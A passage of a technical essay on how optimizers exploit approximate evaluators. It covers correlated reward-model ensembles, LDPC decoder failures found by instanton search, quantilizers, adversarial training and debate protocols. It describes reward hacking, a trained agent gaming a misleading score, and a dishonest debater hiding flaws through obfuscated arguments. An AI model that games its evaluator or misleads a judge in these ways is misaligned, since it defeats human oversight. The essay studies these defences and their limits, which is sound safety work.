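Adding members shrinks only the part of the error that members don't share, and disagreement measures only that part. If the shared and unshared parts each have a variance of 0.5, the error variance is 1 with one member, 0.625 with four, and about 0.5 with a thousand. In one of the tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If further models had been equally correlated, adding any number of them would have left the ensemble equivalent to fewer than two.

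*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking when their members are independent draws that approximate the true reward. But models that share training data and a starting point can all be wrong in the same direction, which makes their average wrong too.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates an answer by 5 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 5 points better and no member had made a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, showing the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse in accuracy.

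Even when outside evidence shows that the members of an ensemble share an error, it may not show why. Suppose all the members overrate answers that sound confident. The exact posterior might include many reward functions without this flaw, and the ensemble might have missed them because every member's training started from the same point. That would be a failure of approximation, and a better sampler could fix it. But if the people who compared the answers were swayed by a confident tone, and the model treats their choices as reliable, the exact posterior would have the same flaw.

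## Belief-propagation decoders and their rare failures

With error-correcting codes, it is often possible to tell whether a failure came from the algorithm or the model. Engineers choose the prior, and in a simulation they also choose the noise, so the decoder's model is exactly right. Very strong noise can make even an optimal decoder fail, but any failure that an optimal decoder would have avoided is an error of computation. When a neural network misclassifies an image, nobody can compute the exact posterior to make this distinction.

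### Decoding as inference

A code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. A *low-density parity-check* (LDPC) code defines this redundancy with checks that each cover a few bits. A string of bits is a valid *codeword* only if every check covers an even number of ones. Robert Gallager proposed these codes in the early 1960s, and satellite television and high-speed Ethernet now use them.

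One much-studied example, the Tanner code, has 155 bits and 93 checks. Each bit belongs to three checks, and each check covers five bits. There are 2⁶⁴ codewords, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and any two of them differ in at least 20 places.

Suppose the sender transmits each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, and the channel adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. All codewords have the same prior probability, so after receiving the numbers x, the posterior probability of a codeword c is proportional to

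exp(−|x − c|² / 2σ²)

where |x − c| is the distance between x and the transmitted form of c. The most probable codeword is therefore the nearest one, and a decoder that always picks it is optimal. In the terms of the first section, x is the evidence and the model stays fixed.

Berlekamp, McEliece and Van Tilborg (1978) proved in *On the inherent intractability of certain coding problems* that the general problem of finding the nearest codeword is NP-complete for linear codes, a family that includes LDPC codes. This worst-case result doesn't show that the Tanner code is hard to decode. But no receiver can compare x with 10¹⁹ codewords one by one, so practical decoders approximate.

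### Passing messages around loops

The usual approximation is *belief propagation*. It uses a graph with a node for every bit and every check, and an edge wherever a check covers a bit. The nodes exchange messages along the edges. Each message is the logarithm of some odds, so a positive number favours 0 and a negative number favours 1. Bit i starts with Lᵢ = 2xᵢ/σ², the log-odds from its own received value. In each round,

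bit i to check a: m(i→a) = Lᵢ + Σ m(b→i)

check a to bit i: m(a→i) = 2 tanh⁻¹( Π tanh( m(j→a) / 2 ) )

The sum runs over the other checks b that cover bit i, and the product runs over the other bits j in check a. The first formula adds up evidence from separate sources. The second gives the log-odds that the other bits in the check contain an even number of ones, in which case bit i must be 0. For example, if the other four bits send 2, 2, 2 and −1, the check sends −0.41, which is weak evidence that the fifth bit is 1. After the last round, the decoder adds Lᵢ to all the messages arriving at bit i and chooses 0 if the total is positive or 1 if it is negative.

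When the noise is weak, the second formula reduces to a simpler rule called *min-sum*, which multiplies the signs of the incoming messages and keeps the smallest magnitude. In the example it would give −1.

On a graph without loops, belief propagation computes the exact posterior of every bit, much as variable elimination does on a chain. But useful LDPC codes have loops. The shortest loops in the Tanner code pass through four bits and four checks, so by the second round some bits have received the same evidence by two routes. The formula treats the two messages as independent, so it counts that evidence twice.

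Belief propagation usually decodes low-density parity-check codes well under random noise. *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) reports that these codes come close to the Shannon limit, the theoretical boundary of reliable communication. *The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) shows how to calculate a maximum rate for a given type of decoder and channel. Below this rate, a randomly chosen long code almost certainly achieves any desired error probability. Because both the noise and the code are random, this average-case guarantee provides little information about a particular code of a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

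### The error floor

As the noise gets weaker, the share of words that the decoder gets wrong drops steeply at first, then much more slowly. Engineers call the flatter part of this curve the *error floor*. An optimal decoder's curve would not flatten abruptly like this, according to *Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes* (Chilappagari, Chertkov and colleagues, 2009).

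The best-known case is the Margulis code, which has 2,640 bits and 1,320 checks. David MacKay and Michael Postol found that its error floor began at about one wrong word in a million, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.4 decibels. In 2003, the coding theorist Thomas Richardson reported a higher floor for the same code, with the error rate still at one in a million at 2.8 decibels.

Richardson attributed these failures to *trapping sets*, small groups of bits for which the decoder never settles on the correct values. An (*a*, *b*) trapping set has *a* bits, and *b* checks fail when all of those bits are wrong. One of the two kinds that dominate in the Margulis code is (14, 4), so 14 bits can be wrong while only four of the 1,320 checks fail.

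The Tanner code contains 155 trapping sets of type (5, 3), in which five wrong bits cause only three checks to fail. The five bits have 15 connections to checks. Six checks cover two of the wrong bits each, and these checks pass because two errors cancel out. The other three checks cover one wrong bit each and fail. Each of the five bits therefore has at least two passing checks out of three, so most of the local evidence favours leaving it as it is.

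Ordinary testing can't measure very low error floors. Hard drives need error rates of about 10⁻¹⁵. *Error Floor Approximation for LDPC Codes in the AWGN Channel* (Butler and Siegel, 2014) reports a simulation that took 8,600 hours to observe 154 failures at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. At that speed, a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would appear about once in 115,000 years. Richardson instead started from known trapping sets, simulated noise that makes them likely to cause failures, and corrected for how improbable that noise is.

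The failures that testing finds may also differ in kind from those it misses. In a code for quantum computers described in *Breaking the Orthogonality Barrier in Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026), every failure observed at error rates above 10⁻⁷ left hundreds of errors uncorrected. Around 10⁻⁸, most failures involved trapping sets with only tens of bits. Testing that stopped at 10⁻⁷ would have missed this second kind of failure, which becomes the most common at lower noise.

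Butler and Siegel's simulation also showed that much of the Margulis floor came from the cap that many decoders put on message size to avoid numerical overflow. Without a cap, correct messages from the rest of the graph can keep growing until they outweigh the wrong ones inside a trapping set. Butler and Siegel wrote a decoder that needs no cap and tested it on the same code and noise, with the same message formulas. It showed no floor down to 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and only one of its 154 failures was a (14, 4) trapping set.

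### Searching for the most probable failure

In 2005 Stepanov, Chernyak and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of weaknesses in modern error correction codes*, turned the study of rare failures into an optimization problem. They looked for the most probable noise that makes the decoder fail, which they called an *instanton*, a term from physics. The probability density of a noise pattern with squared length l² is proportional to

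exp(−l² / 2σ²)

so the most probable failure is the shortest noise pattern that causes one.

Because the code and the channel are symmetric, the search only needs to consider the case where the sender transmits the all-zeros codeword. It picks a direction in the 155-dimensional space of noise patterns and finds, by repeatedly halving an interval, how long the noise in that direction must be for the decoder to fail. It then looks for directions in which this length is smaller, using a standard method nicknamed "amoeba", which keeps a set of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst of them with a better one. Annealing, which adds randomness that decreases over time, helps it avoid poor local minima. The search doesn't need gradients or knowledge of how the decoder works, only the ability to run the decoder and check whether the answer is right.

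For min-sum with four rounds on the Tanner code, the shortest noise vector that the search found to cause a failure has a squared length of 10.076, and the next two have 10.203 and 10.298. An optimal decoder fails only if the noise moves x at least halfway to another codeword. The nearest codewords differ from x in 20 places, so the noise needs a squared length of at least 20.

When σ is 0.5, the noise that defeats min-sum has about 400 million times the probability density of the shortest noise that could defeat an optimal decoder. Random noise at this level has an average squared length of about 39, and min-sum nearly always corrects it. The noise that the search found is only half as long as typical random noise, but it is concentrated on 12 of the 155 bits. Under the exact posterior, the correct codeword is still at least 10²⁰ times as probable as any other codeword. Yet min-sum computes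 log-odds of exactly zero for one of the bits, and slightly more noise of the same kind makes it choose the wrong value for that bit.

### Why so little noise is enough

After four rounds, min-sum's decision about a bit is exactly the optimal decision for a different model, as Niclas Wiberg showed in the 1990s. This model is a tree with the bit at its root. The root connects to its three checks, each check connects to its four other bits, and each of those bits connects to its other checks, until there are four generations of bits below the root. The tree has 7,021 bits, all copies of the original 155.

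In the tree, two copies of the same bit can have different values, so some assignments pass every check but don't correspond to any codeword. These are called *pseudocodewords*. Min-sum fails on a bit when the noise makes a pseudocodeword with the wrong value for that bit at least as probable as the correct assignment.

The pseudocodeword behind the shortest noise differs from the correct assignment in 46 places, one at the root and then 3, 6, 12 and 24 in the generations below. If these were copies of 46 different bits, the noise would need a squared length of 46. But they are copies of only 12 bits, and noise on any bit affects all of its copies. Let nᵢ be the number of changed copies of bit i. The shortest noise that makes the pseudocodeword as probable as the correct assignment has

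l² = (Σ nᵢ)² / Σ nᵢ² = 46² / 210 ≈ 10.08

For a real codeword that differs in 20 bits, each nᵢ is 1 and the formula gives 20² / 20 = 20. So the damage comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. The failure is still computational, because the tree is a by-product of the algorithm and the engineers never believed it was the correct model, even though one could say that the decoder does exact inference in it.

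More computation helps the decoder only a little. Stepanov and Chertkov, in *Instanton analysis of Low-Density-Parity-Check codes in the error-floor regime*, studied decoders that run for hundreds of rounds. Noise that defeats these decoders is harder to search for, because a slight change in the noise can completely alter the outcome. They first varied the noise on the 12 bits from the four-round result, then let it vary on all the others. They found noise with a squared length of 12.45 that still defeats the decoder after 400 rounds, so a hundred times as much computation closed at most a quarter of the gap to an optimal decoder. The failure rate predicted from this one noise pattern also agreed well with simulations of decoders that run for many rounds.

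The search can miss the worst failures. In a smaller Margulis code with 672 bits, some codewords differ in only 16 places, so noise with a squared length of 16 is enough to defeat any decoder. A hundred searches from random starting points, against an eight-round decoder, found no failure-causing noise with a squared length below 19. The search found shorter patterns only when Stepanov and Chertkov started it near one of them. They explain that the region of noise patterns around the worst failure is small, so a search from a random starting point seldom finds it. For the same reason, the code does better at moderate noise levels than its worst failure would suggest. An optimizer that searches at random could also miss an evaluator's worst mistakes, but one with a good starting point could still find them.

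### Removing the trapping sets

Failures are easier to count on channels that flip bits instead of adding Gaussian noise. Any two codewords of the Tanner code differ in at least 20 places, so an optimal decoder corrects any nine flips. Gallager's simplest decoder, which passes only single-bit messages, can fail after three. Chilappagari and colleagues report that each of the 155 trapping sets of type (5, 3) contains three bits that cause such a failure when flipped. If each bit flips with probability 0.001, these patterns alone occur in more than one transmission in ten million. An optimal decoder could fail only after ten or more flips, which occur in fewer than one transmission in 10¹⁴.

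The same structures also cause problems for a much better decoder based on linear programming. It looks for the most probable codeword but allows bits to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. If every bit comes out as a whole number, the result is guaranteed to be the most probable codeword. Otherwise, the fractional bits show that the decoder has failed, so it is an errorless heuristic for finding that codeword.

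Chilappagari and colleagues describe a search for this decoder's failures that provably finishes in a few steps. It starts with enough flips to cause a failure. The decoder's wrong answer is a pseudocodeword, which the search uses to find a smaller set of flips that also causes a failure. It repeats this until removing any one flip would let the decoder succeed. In 2,000 runs, it found 155 different failures with five flips each, and in every one the flips were the five bits of a (5, 3) trapping set.

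They then built another 155-bit code by adding edges to the graph one at a time without ever completing a (5, 3) trapping set. The smallest number of flips that could make Gallager's decoder fail rose from three to four. With a flip probability of 0.001, this should make failures in the error floor roughly 200 times rarer. For the linear programming decoder, the number rose from five to six, and an exhaustive check confirmed that this decoder corrects any five flips. The structures in the new code that are most harmful to Gallager's decoder are 662 trapping sets of type (4, 4).

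### Decoders for quantum computers

Recent work on this subject mostly concerns quantum computers, which need LDPC codes because their components often fail. The decoder uses the failed checks to infer which faults occurred. *Sharp Error-Rate Transitions in Quantum QC-LDPC Codes under Joint BP Decoding* (2025) reports an error floor in which the typical failure again involves only a few bits.

In *Trapping Sets of Detector Error Models*, Pacenti, Raveendran and Vasić (2026) tested three modern decoders for a code that uses 144 quantum bits to store 12. They listed all 92 million structures of a certain type with up to five possible faults, then ran each decoder on every combination of one to four faults within them. The code can in principle correct any five faults, but all three decoders failed on some combinations of four, and one failed on some combinations of three.

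The structures came in 2,851 shapes, but only 71 caused a decoder called RelayBP to fail. Three of these shapes accounted for 76% of the structures on which it failed, and the same three ranked highest for a second decoder that works quite differently. Shape alone didn't determine failure, because nearly all of the 71 shapes caused failures in some parts of the graph and not in others. Pacenti and colleagues also used the list to predict error rates at low noise. The prediction for RelayBP closely matched simulations, while the predictions for the other two decoders were too low by less than a factor of ten.

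Failures like these can become common without anyone searching for them. *BP-based qLDPC Decoding under Long-range Correlated Noise* (2026) tested decoders on noise in which distant faults tend to occur together. On one of its circuits, the decoder beam8 failed in a quarter of trials. The smallest fault patterns that defeated it were not especially difficult, since beam64, a wider version of the same search, could handle all of them and an older method could handle 97%. The paper concludes that beam8 did so badly because the correlated noise produced these patterns very often.

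### From decoders to evaluators

Belief propagation can also count evidence twice on other networks with loops. For example, an evaluator that conditions on a drug trial report could become overconfident if the algorithm treats several sentences based on the same measurement as independent. This could happen even if the model represents the dependence correctly, because the algorithm's approximation can lose it. The 12-bit noise pattern shows how much a search can gain by concentrating on inputs that the algorithm counts many times.

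However, the instanton search, like the finder for SAT solvers, looks for failures instead of high scores. This is possible because whoever runs it knows which codeword the sender transmitted. The company doesn't know the right scores for its designs, so it can't easily test its own evaluator this way.

Listing the failures in advance also requires a suitable algorithm. Pacenti and colleagues could list them because message-passing decoders tend to fail on small, local structures in a known graph. They stopped at structures with five faults because larger ones would not fit in memory. They note that the approach works only for message-passing decoders, and that nobody yet knows which structures are harmful for AI-based decoders. A neural network that estimates posteriors has no comparable list of parts to check.

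The biggest difference is that code designers can choose their model, while the company's model has to describe how designs behave in the real world. If a trapping set causes decoding failures, code designers can switch to another code of the same length, and the new model is just as accurate because the sender now uses the new code. If two properties of a bridge depend on each other, removing that connection from the company's model might make inference easier, but it would replace a calculation error with an error in the model.

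## Ways to protect an approximate evaluator, and their limits

The company can't choose its world the way code designers choose a code, so it has to protect the evaluator in other ways.

### Answering "don't know"

Bogdanov and Trevisan show how to build an errorless heuristic, which may refuse to answer but never answers wrongly, from any algorithm that is always right and fast on average. Such an algorithm needs t steps or more with probability at most p(n)/t^ε, so to keep refusals below a share δ of instances, one can stop it after

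(p(n)/δ)^(1/ε)

steps and answer "don't know" if it hasn't finished. For example, if p(n) = n and ε = 1/2, then limiting refusals to 1% of instances of size 1,000 takes 10¹⁰ steps, and limiting them to 0.1% takes 10¹². The conversion also works in reverse. An algorithm can call the heuristic with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until it gets an answer, and it will be fast on average.

A randomized version may be wrong on up to a quarter of its runs for any instance. The evaluator runs it many times, refuses if more than a third of the runs return "don't know", and otherwise returns the most common answer. The chance of a wrong answer then shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

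An errorless evaluator is never wrong on any instance, so no optimizer can find an input that makes it give a wrong answer. But it can return "don't know", and the bound on how often it does so holds only for the distribution used in the proof. An evaluator that returns "don't know" for 1% of the engineers' designs might do so for all the best ones. If the values of designs follow a standard normal distribution and the evaluator returns "don't know" for the top 1%, no design it accepts is worth more than 2.33, although the best of 10,000 designs is worth 3.85 on average. In Impagliazzo's chip-design example, an errorless checker would never pass a faulty circuit, but it might return "don't know" for every minimal one.

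### Why a posterior rarely comes with a proof

Running an algorithm with a deadline gives an errorless heuristic only if the algorithm is exact whenever it finishes. A Markov chain sampler can stop at any time and still return an estimate, so the evaluator needs another way to check its answer.

It is much easier to show that a hypothesis h is improbable than that it is probable. The denominator of Bayes' rule, P(D), is a sum over all the hypotheses. If h contributes 10⁻³⁰ to that sum, and the evaluator has found other hypotheses that together contribute 10⁻²⁸, then h has a posterior probability below 1%, whatever the remaining hypotheses contribute. To show that h is probable, the evaluator would have to show that all the hypotheses it hasn't examined together contribute little compared with h.

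In Cooper's network, even a proof that P(Y = 1) is zero would prove that the formula has no solution, and nobody knows how to write short proofs of that in general. If exact probabilities always had short, easily checked proofs, then by Toda's theorem so would the answers to every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which most theorists don't expect.

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, found a way to bound P(D) from both sides when the data come from the model itself. The lower bound uses a method called annealed importance sampling. It draws a hypothesis from the prior and moves it towards the posterior through a series of distributions proportional to

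P(h) · P(D | h)^β

where β rises from 0 to 1. At each stage, the program multiplies a running weight by the likelihood raised to the power of the increase in β, then takes a Markov chain step. The final weight equals P(D) on average, but most runs give a lower number because a few enormous weights can dominate the average. The probability that the logarithm of the weight exceeds log P(D) by more than b is less than e^(−b), or 0.7% for b = 5. This holds however badly the Markov chain works.

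For the upper bound, the program runs the same stages backwards from an exact posterior sample, which gives an estimate of 1/P(D). Exact samples are usually unavailable, but the program can create one by drawing h from the prior and then generating D from h. That h is an exact sample from the posterior given D.

The gap between the two bounds also measures the quality of the sampler. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved that the average gap is at least as large as the *Jeffreys divergence* between the sampler's output and the true posterior. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so it is large if the sampler misses a peak of the posterior or visits improbable regions too often. Two bell curves of equal width have a Jeffreys divergence of 1 if their centres are one standard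 deviation apart.

Real data have no planted hypothesis, so Grosse and colleagues fit the model's settings to the real data, simulate new data with those settings, measure the gap on the simulated data, and check that the sampler behaves similarly on both. Only the bounds for simulated data are rigorous. A drug-trial report that an optimizer wrote to get a high score may look nothing like a simulated one, which leaves only the lower bound on P(D). That bound could still expose a report whose score depends on one overrated hypothesis, if the sampler finds better explanations. Comparing several algorithms can't replace the missing upper bound, because very different estimators sometimes agree closely on an answer that is far from the truth.

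### Accepting only easy candidates

The company could accept only designs for which exact inference is provably feasible, such as those whose networks have a treewidth of at most 10. Finding the best tree decomposition can be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy, so the company can require the optimizer to submit a decomposition with each design. No design that passes this check can make the evaluator miscalculate, whatever its source.

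This requires the company to reject every design that has no such decomposition, however good it is. The optimizer may also get a design accepted by leaving connections out of its description. The evaluator will then compute an exact score for the wrong design. The company can prevent this by building the network from the design itself.

Exact calculation also does nothing about a wrong prior, which in an earlier example left the winner worth only 40% of its score.

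### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an optimizer called a *quantilizer*, which ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a person and a maximizer when the base distribution is human behaviour.

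Suppose the company draws N designs from the base distribution and picks one at random from the qN with the highest scores. If the failure set has probability p, then on average Np of the draws are in it. The chance of picking any one of them is at most 1/(qN), so

P(the chosen design is in the failure set) ≤ Np · 1/(qN) = p/q

The same bound applies to harm of any kind. No design becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base distribution, so for any cost c(x) that is never negative,

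expected cost after selection ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of an ordinary design. If an ordinary design has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, its expected loss is $1,000, and the quantilizer's is at most $100,000.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates. In the failure-set example, where one design in 10,000 got a score of 10 but was worthless on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks a failure 1% of the time. The average true value of its choice is about 2.6 whether it draws 10,000 designs or 10 million. But the value of the highest-scoring design fell to zero as the search grew.

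Choosing the best of 100 also limits the density ratio to 100, but Taylor proved that no rule with this limit achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring designs all the probability the limit allows and gives the others none.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how often designs from the base distribution fail. If 1% of them are failures, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may pick only failures. Guaranteeing a risk below 0.1% with the same q requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁵, and establishing that rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

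MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. If the company uses three separate quantilizers with q = 0.01 to choose three parts of the same bridge, a dangerous combination of parts can become a million (100³) times as probable.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on hidden benefits being limited. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true value of an action into its score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part has an upper limit, a quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy that deviates equally far from the base distribution. Without such a limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee, because large hidden gains can cancel large hidden losses in the base distribution and make it look harmless. Suppose 1% of ordinary designs have a hidden loss of 1,000 and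 another 1% have a hidden gain of 1,000. The average is zero, but if the designs with losses get the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to keep hopping and travel far, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximizing agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In a pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while these were neural networks trained on a limited number of examples. The top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball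 games contained only 38.

Adding noise to the scores before choosing the highest also weakens selection. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a method of this kind, assuming Gaussian errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a scale of 1, the average overestimate levels off at 1 as the number of candidates grows, while without noise it grows indefinitely. However, the chosen answer then outscores a random one only 76% of the time.

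Multiplying each candidate's base probability by e^score and rescaling would give the same two limits, but this relies on the Gaussian assumption. In the failure-set example, that rule would pick a failure 57% of the time, because a score of 10 multiplies a design's weight by about 22,000. A quantilizer needs no assumption about the errors because it limits the density ratio directly.

Other results show that limiting the search can help, but the user still has to find the right limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that restricting how far an optimizer moves from its starting point also restricts how much it can overestimate. Using this result requires knowing how large the errors can be at each distance, which is close to what the company wanted to learn. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a crude measure of what people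 want can improve on current performance if the optimizer's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. With enough capability, optimizing the same kind of measure leads to catastrophe.

### Adding randomness

In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. An adversary picks any input x, and a small amount of random noise then changes it. The algorithm's smoothed running time is its average time on the noisy input, for the worst choice of x:

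max over x of E[ T(x + σg) ]

Spielman and Teng proved that if independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ is added to the numbers in any linear program, one version of the simplex method solves it in expected time at most polynomial in the program's size and 1/σ. Small random changes therefore nearly always make a linear program that is hard for this method easy.

An evaluator could use this idea by adding noise to a design's measurements before scoring it, so that the optimizer no longer controls the exact input. This works if the failures are isolated points, but not if they fill a region much larger than the noise. Some problems remain intractable even with noise, such as posterior sampling in the diffusion-model construction of Gupta and colleagues, where the measurement already contains random noise. Many candidates also have no meaningful small changes. For example,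 replacing one random character in a program usually stops it from running or changes what it does.

*Randomized smoothing* makes predictions more stable by classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and one label gets a share p of the votes, no change to the input shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 1.16. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the outcome is correct, and an optimizer can propose designs much further away than this distance.

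Fresh random numbers protect against sampling errors. In an earlier example, the winner was usually a design for which the evaluator's 100 random hypotheses happened to include one with a probability of one in a million. If the company scores the winner again with 100 new hypotheses, the chance of repeating the mistake is one in 10,000. But if the optimizer can resubmit the same design 10,000 times and keep the highest score, it has a 63% chance of repeating the mistake at least once.

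Repeating the evaluation, however many times, does not remove errors that occur on most runs, which is why the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues covers randomized solvers. Keeping the evaluator secret is also a weak defence, because an optimizer can learn about it from its scores or practise on a substitute evaluator.

### Training on attacks

If searches keep finding inputs that fool the evaluator, the company can add those inputs to the training data with the correct answers. This is called *adversarial training*. The usual method is to find the small change to each training example that most increases the error, and to train a single network on the changed examples.

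Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, turned this into a Bayesian model with a probability distribution over attacks. If P(x′ | x, w) is the probability that an attacker turns the input x into x′ when the network has weights w, the likelihood of a label y becomes

∫ P(y | x′, w) · P(x′ | x, w) dx′

Training with this likelihood favours weights that predict the label well across many possible attacks. A second defence leaves training unchanged. It compares each input with every training example and averages the predictions for those examples, giving more weight to the ones that an attack could plausibly have turned into that input. This requires storing all the training data.

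The table shows results for attacks that change an input by a total length of up to 2. For handwritten digits (MNIST), it gives accuracy before and after 50 steps of projected gradient descent. For wine quality, it gives the root-mean-square error before and after Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | Wine error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% → 6% | 0.75 → 22.47 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% → 14% | 0.76 → 8.60 |
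| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% → 70% | 0.74 → 1.53 |
| Training on attacks by a second network | 96% → 60% | 0.79 → 0.96 |
| Working backwards from the input | 89% → 81% | 1.11 → 1.08 |

The conventional method used a one-step attack on half of the training data. Adding Gaussian noise to that attack raised accuracy on attacked digits from 14% to 67%. The unaltered half also mattered, because a network trained only on attacks by a second network classified only 59% of unaltered digits correctly.

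These improvements are large, but they don't show that the posterior approximation got better. The new likelihood accounts for attackers, so the model changed, and Arce and colleagues still used variational inference to fit it. Even with the best of these defences, the classifier misclassified 19% of attacked digits. That error rate might be acceptable for reading postcodes, but an optimizer can exploit an evaluator that overrates even one design.

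Adversarial training also requires correct answers for the inputs it adds. Slightly altered digits keep their original labels, but if an optimizer changes a bridge, somebody has to work out the new score. The retrained evaluator is still a fixed program with a time limit, so the theorem of Gutfreund and colleagues applies to it too.

### Making the optimizer argue for its candidates

An evaluator that can't compute a score may still be able to check an argument for it. In *debate*, an AI safety method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

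A dishonest debater can exploit the difficulty of checking the smaller claims. Suppose it says that a large number is prime when the number is actually the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding a false one means finding a factor, which may be intractable. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has also come up in experiments with debate.

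*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* splits the claim into subclaims, an *estimator* gives probabilities for them, and the prover then picks the subclaim to examine next. In each round, the protocol draws random answers to the subclaims from the estimator's probabilities and checks what they imply about the claim above. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability for that claim, but only if the prover predicted the direction of the difference. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

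In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true. The prover can't locate the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimator is off by only a tenth. If the prover splits that claim in the same way, the next error is about a hundredth, so a prover that can't identify a flaw in the probabilities gains almost nothing.

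An honest prover also needs to be able to win, and this requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning that majority means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If exactly one random step is wrong each time, every step is 99% reliable but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. (An error in how an earlier version of the paper defined stability had invalidated its main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

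For a debate with d levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the answers to all the subclaims, can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator. For any prover, some estimator limits the average payoff to about this amount multiplied by the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The second result doesn't require stability, so the protocol may reject a correct argument that is fragile, but a dishonest prover gains nothing on average by offering a fragile one.

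The honest payoff can be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it is 1/256, so training may need hundreds of debates to get a useful signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

In this protocol, the estimator moves after the prover's strategy is fixed. This reverses the company's usual position, in which the optimizer searches for weaknesses in a finished evaluator. But the proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the hard questions that debate is meant for. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but ordinary training would have to find one.

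The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions. Payoffs reward correct answers overall, but the judge can't always tell which side is right about a particular question. If a trained prover is wrong about 0.5% of designs and the company builds the highest-scoring of 200, the chance that the prover is wrong about the chosen design could rise to 63%. The last round also depends on human judgment, so if people share a mistaken belief about what makes a bridge safe, the protocol will reward a prover for arguing from it.
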